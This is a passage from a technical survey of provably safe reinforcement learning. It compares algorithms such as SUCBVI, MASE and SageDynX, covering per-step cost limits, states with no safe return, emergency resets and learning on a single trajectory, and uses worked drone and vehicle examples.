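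NCS-LSVI first plays random actions close to the known safe one, until its cost estimates are accurate enough that small changes in them no longer shift the estimated safe set abruptly. It then continues much as SLUCB-QVI does, with regret of order √K. With five features, 10 steps, cost noise of 0.5, δ = 0.05 and a size of 0.1 for both gap-free zones, the theorem requires an opening phase of about 100 million episodes in a run of a billion. In a simulation of the merging car, 2,000 episodes were enough for sublinear regret, and the learner never broke its lane-keeping limit. A separate, pretrained module prevented collisions by removing dangerous actions, so the experiment did not test whether the learner can discover collision limits safely.

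A per-step limit is stricter than an episode budget, but its regret bound can be smaller. In the comparison by Kitamura and colleagues, when the margins are equal, the bound for NCS-LSVI is smaller than the bound for their own OPSE-LCMDP by a factor of DH² (2,000 for 20 features and 10 steps). But the learner with per-step limits starts with much more information. It is given a safe action for every state, including states it has never visited, so it can never reach a state without one.

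### States that are harmless now but lead to danger

Many real systems have states with no way back. Suppose a drone leaves its base with 10 units of charge and uses one unit per kilometre, and the only charger is at the base. After 5 km it has 5 units left, just enough to return. If it flies a sixth kilometre, it still has 4 units and has broken no limit, but it is now 6 km from the base and its battery will run out in mid-air whatever it does next. A learner that checks only the next step would allow the sixth kilometre. A safe learner must also certify that the drone can still return afterwards or continue safely, for example to a second charger within 4 km.

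*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) proposed finding such states by working backwards from the last step of the episode. At that step, the potentially unsafe states are those whose cost exceeds ℓ. At each earlier step, the set also includes any state in which every action has some chance of leading to a state already in the set. In the drone example, the set starts with having an empty battery away from the base. Going one step back adds having 1 unit left more than 1 km away, and the next step back adds having 2 units left more than 2 km away. Two more steps back, the set includes having 4 units left at 6 km. An action is safe only if none of its possible next states is in the set, so the drone must turn back after 5 km.

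Under this definition, any chance of danger makes a policy unsafe, so no policy is safe if every action carries even a one-in-a-million risk of failure. The definition therefore suits problems in which some actions carry no risk.

Xiong and colleagues do not assume that the learner knows any safe action, so zero violation is impossible, for the same reason as with the untested drugs M and N. They bound the step-wise violation, which adds up

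[c(s) − ℓ]₊

over every state s that the learner actually visits, with no offsetting between steps. The strong violation of an episode budget is more lenient, because cheap steps can still offset expensive ones within an episode. With 10 steps and ℓ = 0.2, for example, an episode with one step at 0.9 and nine at 0.1 costs 1.8 in total. This is within a budget of 2, but the step-wise violation is 0.7.

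Their algorithm, SUCBVI, initially treats all states and actions as safe. It reclassifies a state as unsafe once the lower end of the confidence interval for its cost exceeds ℓ, and it records every transition it observes so that it can repeat the backward calculation before each episode. With S states, A actions and T = KH steps in the whole run, the step-wise violation is at most of order

√(ST) + S²AH².

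The √(ST) term comes from visits to states that the learner cannot yet distinguish from safe ones. The other term comes from transitions the learner has not seen before. It can encounter these at most S²AH times, and each one may lead to violations for the rest of the episode. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps per episode, this term is 20,000, the same as violating the limit as badly as possible at every step for 2,000 episodes.

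If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least g, the √(ST) term becomes S/g and the bound no longer grows with the length of the run, apart from logarithmic factors. Xiong and colleagues also prove that any algorithm with reasonably low regret on all problems incurs a violation of order √(ST) on some problem. The two results are compatible because the hardest problem for a longer run can have a smaller g.

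### MASE: an emergency stop

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) keeps the requirement of zero violations and gives the learner a way out of dead ends. Its formulation lets the limit change from step to step, so a per-step rule can also cap the realised total. For the drone, the limit at each step is the remaining charge. That limit can become too tight for any action, for instance if 0.1 remains and every action uses 0.5.

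The MASE algorithm checks each new state for actions whose pessimistic cost is within the current limit. If there are any, the learner must choose one of them. Otherwise, MASE uses an emergency stop, which ends the episode and returns the system to its starting state. The learner therefore never breaks the limit as long as the confidence intervals are correct.

MASE also discourages the decisions that lead to stops. It replaces the reward of the previous action with a penalty equal to a constant divided by the smallest cost uncertainty among the actions now available. With a constant of 1, the penalty is 2 if that uncertainty is 0.5, and 100 if it is 0.01. The penalty is therefore small for an early stop, which may be a false alarm, and large for a stop in a state that the learner knows to be a dead end. Standard reinforcement learning then carries the penalty back to earlier decisions, so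 the learner comes to avoid the sixth kilometre.

The emergency stop is assumed to work from every state, which rules out states with no way back. In practice, no stop button can retrieve a drone with an empty battery from the middle of a lake. Wachi and colleagues cite Mars rovers as a reason for strict safety, but nobody can carry a rover back to its starting point. They consider the assumption natural where a person can step in, which is true of many laboratory robots. They also accept that human help can be too expensive in hazardous places, and they leave for future work a learner that can find its own way back.

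Brogat-Motte and colleagues assume that resets are possible only from some states. A batch chemical reactor, for example, can often restart only before irreversible reactions begin. Their learner estimates the probabilities that the system will stay safe under a control and that it will end in a state that allows a reset. It runs a new control only if the pessimistic estimates of both are high enough. It still relies on resets to repeat experiments from the same starting conditions.

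### Learning on a single trajectory

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes resets. The learner controls one continuing trajectory of a system with unknown dynamics. The allowed states and actions are known, and so is the maximum size of the noise. With probability at least 1−δ, the actual state must stay within the allowed region at all times.

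The learner starts in a known safe set, a region where a known controller can keep the system indefinitely. Every plan it makes must obey the constraints and end in this set, for every model in the confidence set and every possible disturbance. It can replan as soon as it has useful new data, without first returning to the safe set, because the rest of the old plan remains available as a fallback. The drone in the earlier example would never fly the sixth kilometre, because no plan from there ends at the base.

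Unknown dynamics also make it hard to collect data, because the learner cannot be sure of reaching the state it wants to measure. Prajapat and colleagues solve this by choosing a plan that, under at least one plausible model, passes through a highly uncertain state. If the system reaches that state, the learner gets the measurement it wanted. If it strays far from the predicted path, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way, and the data collected there improve it.

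Their algorithm, SageDynX, explores only as much as the task requires. It compares an optimistic estimate of the best achievable reward with a pessimistic estimate for the best certified plan, and stops exploring when the two are close enough. With probability at least 1−δ, it is safe throughout and finds a near-optimal policy after at most n rounds of planning, where n is the largest number that satisfies

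n/(Γβ²) ≤ constant/ε².

Here ε is the accuracy to which it must learn the dynamics, and Γ and β are defined as for ActSafe. The bound is finite if Γ² grows more slowly than n. For a Matérn kernel, this requires a smoothness ν greater than half the number of inputs, which is a weaker condition than the one for ActSafe.

The policy is near-optimal only among policies that start and end in the safe set, keep a small distance from the constraints, and are connected to a certified policy by a continuous path of safe policies. The guarantee covers rewards over a fixed planning horizon, and the noise limits how close to optimal the policy can be. Errors can also compound along a plan. If a difference between two states can grow by 10% per step, then after 50 steps the gap between the planned and actual paths may be more than 1,100 times the largest single-step error.

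Prajapat and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of samples. For the squared exponential kernel and q state variables, it is of order (1/ε²)·(log(1/ε))^(q/2), where ε is now the permitted loss of reward. SageDynX needs at most order (1/ε²)·(log(1/ε))^(2q). They describe the two bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors, but these factors can be large. With four state variables and ε = 0.01, the formulas give about 210,000 and 2 billion samples, ignoring constants. The proof of the lower bound uses a system in which an action's result does not depend on the current state, so the bound reflects how hard the dynamics are to learn, but not the difficulty added by safety or the lack of resets.

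In simulations of a drone with aerodynamic disturbances and a race car, SageDynX had about a tenth of the cumulative regret of a method that explored before pursuing reward. Regret here was the distance from the path of a controller that knew the true dynamics. The theorem limits how long exploration can last but does not bound cumulative regret. The software checked each plan against a finite sample of models rather than the whole confidence set. It took about 32 milliseconds to compute a sequence of controls for the car.
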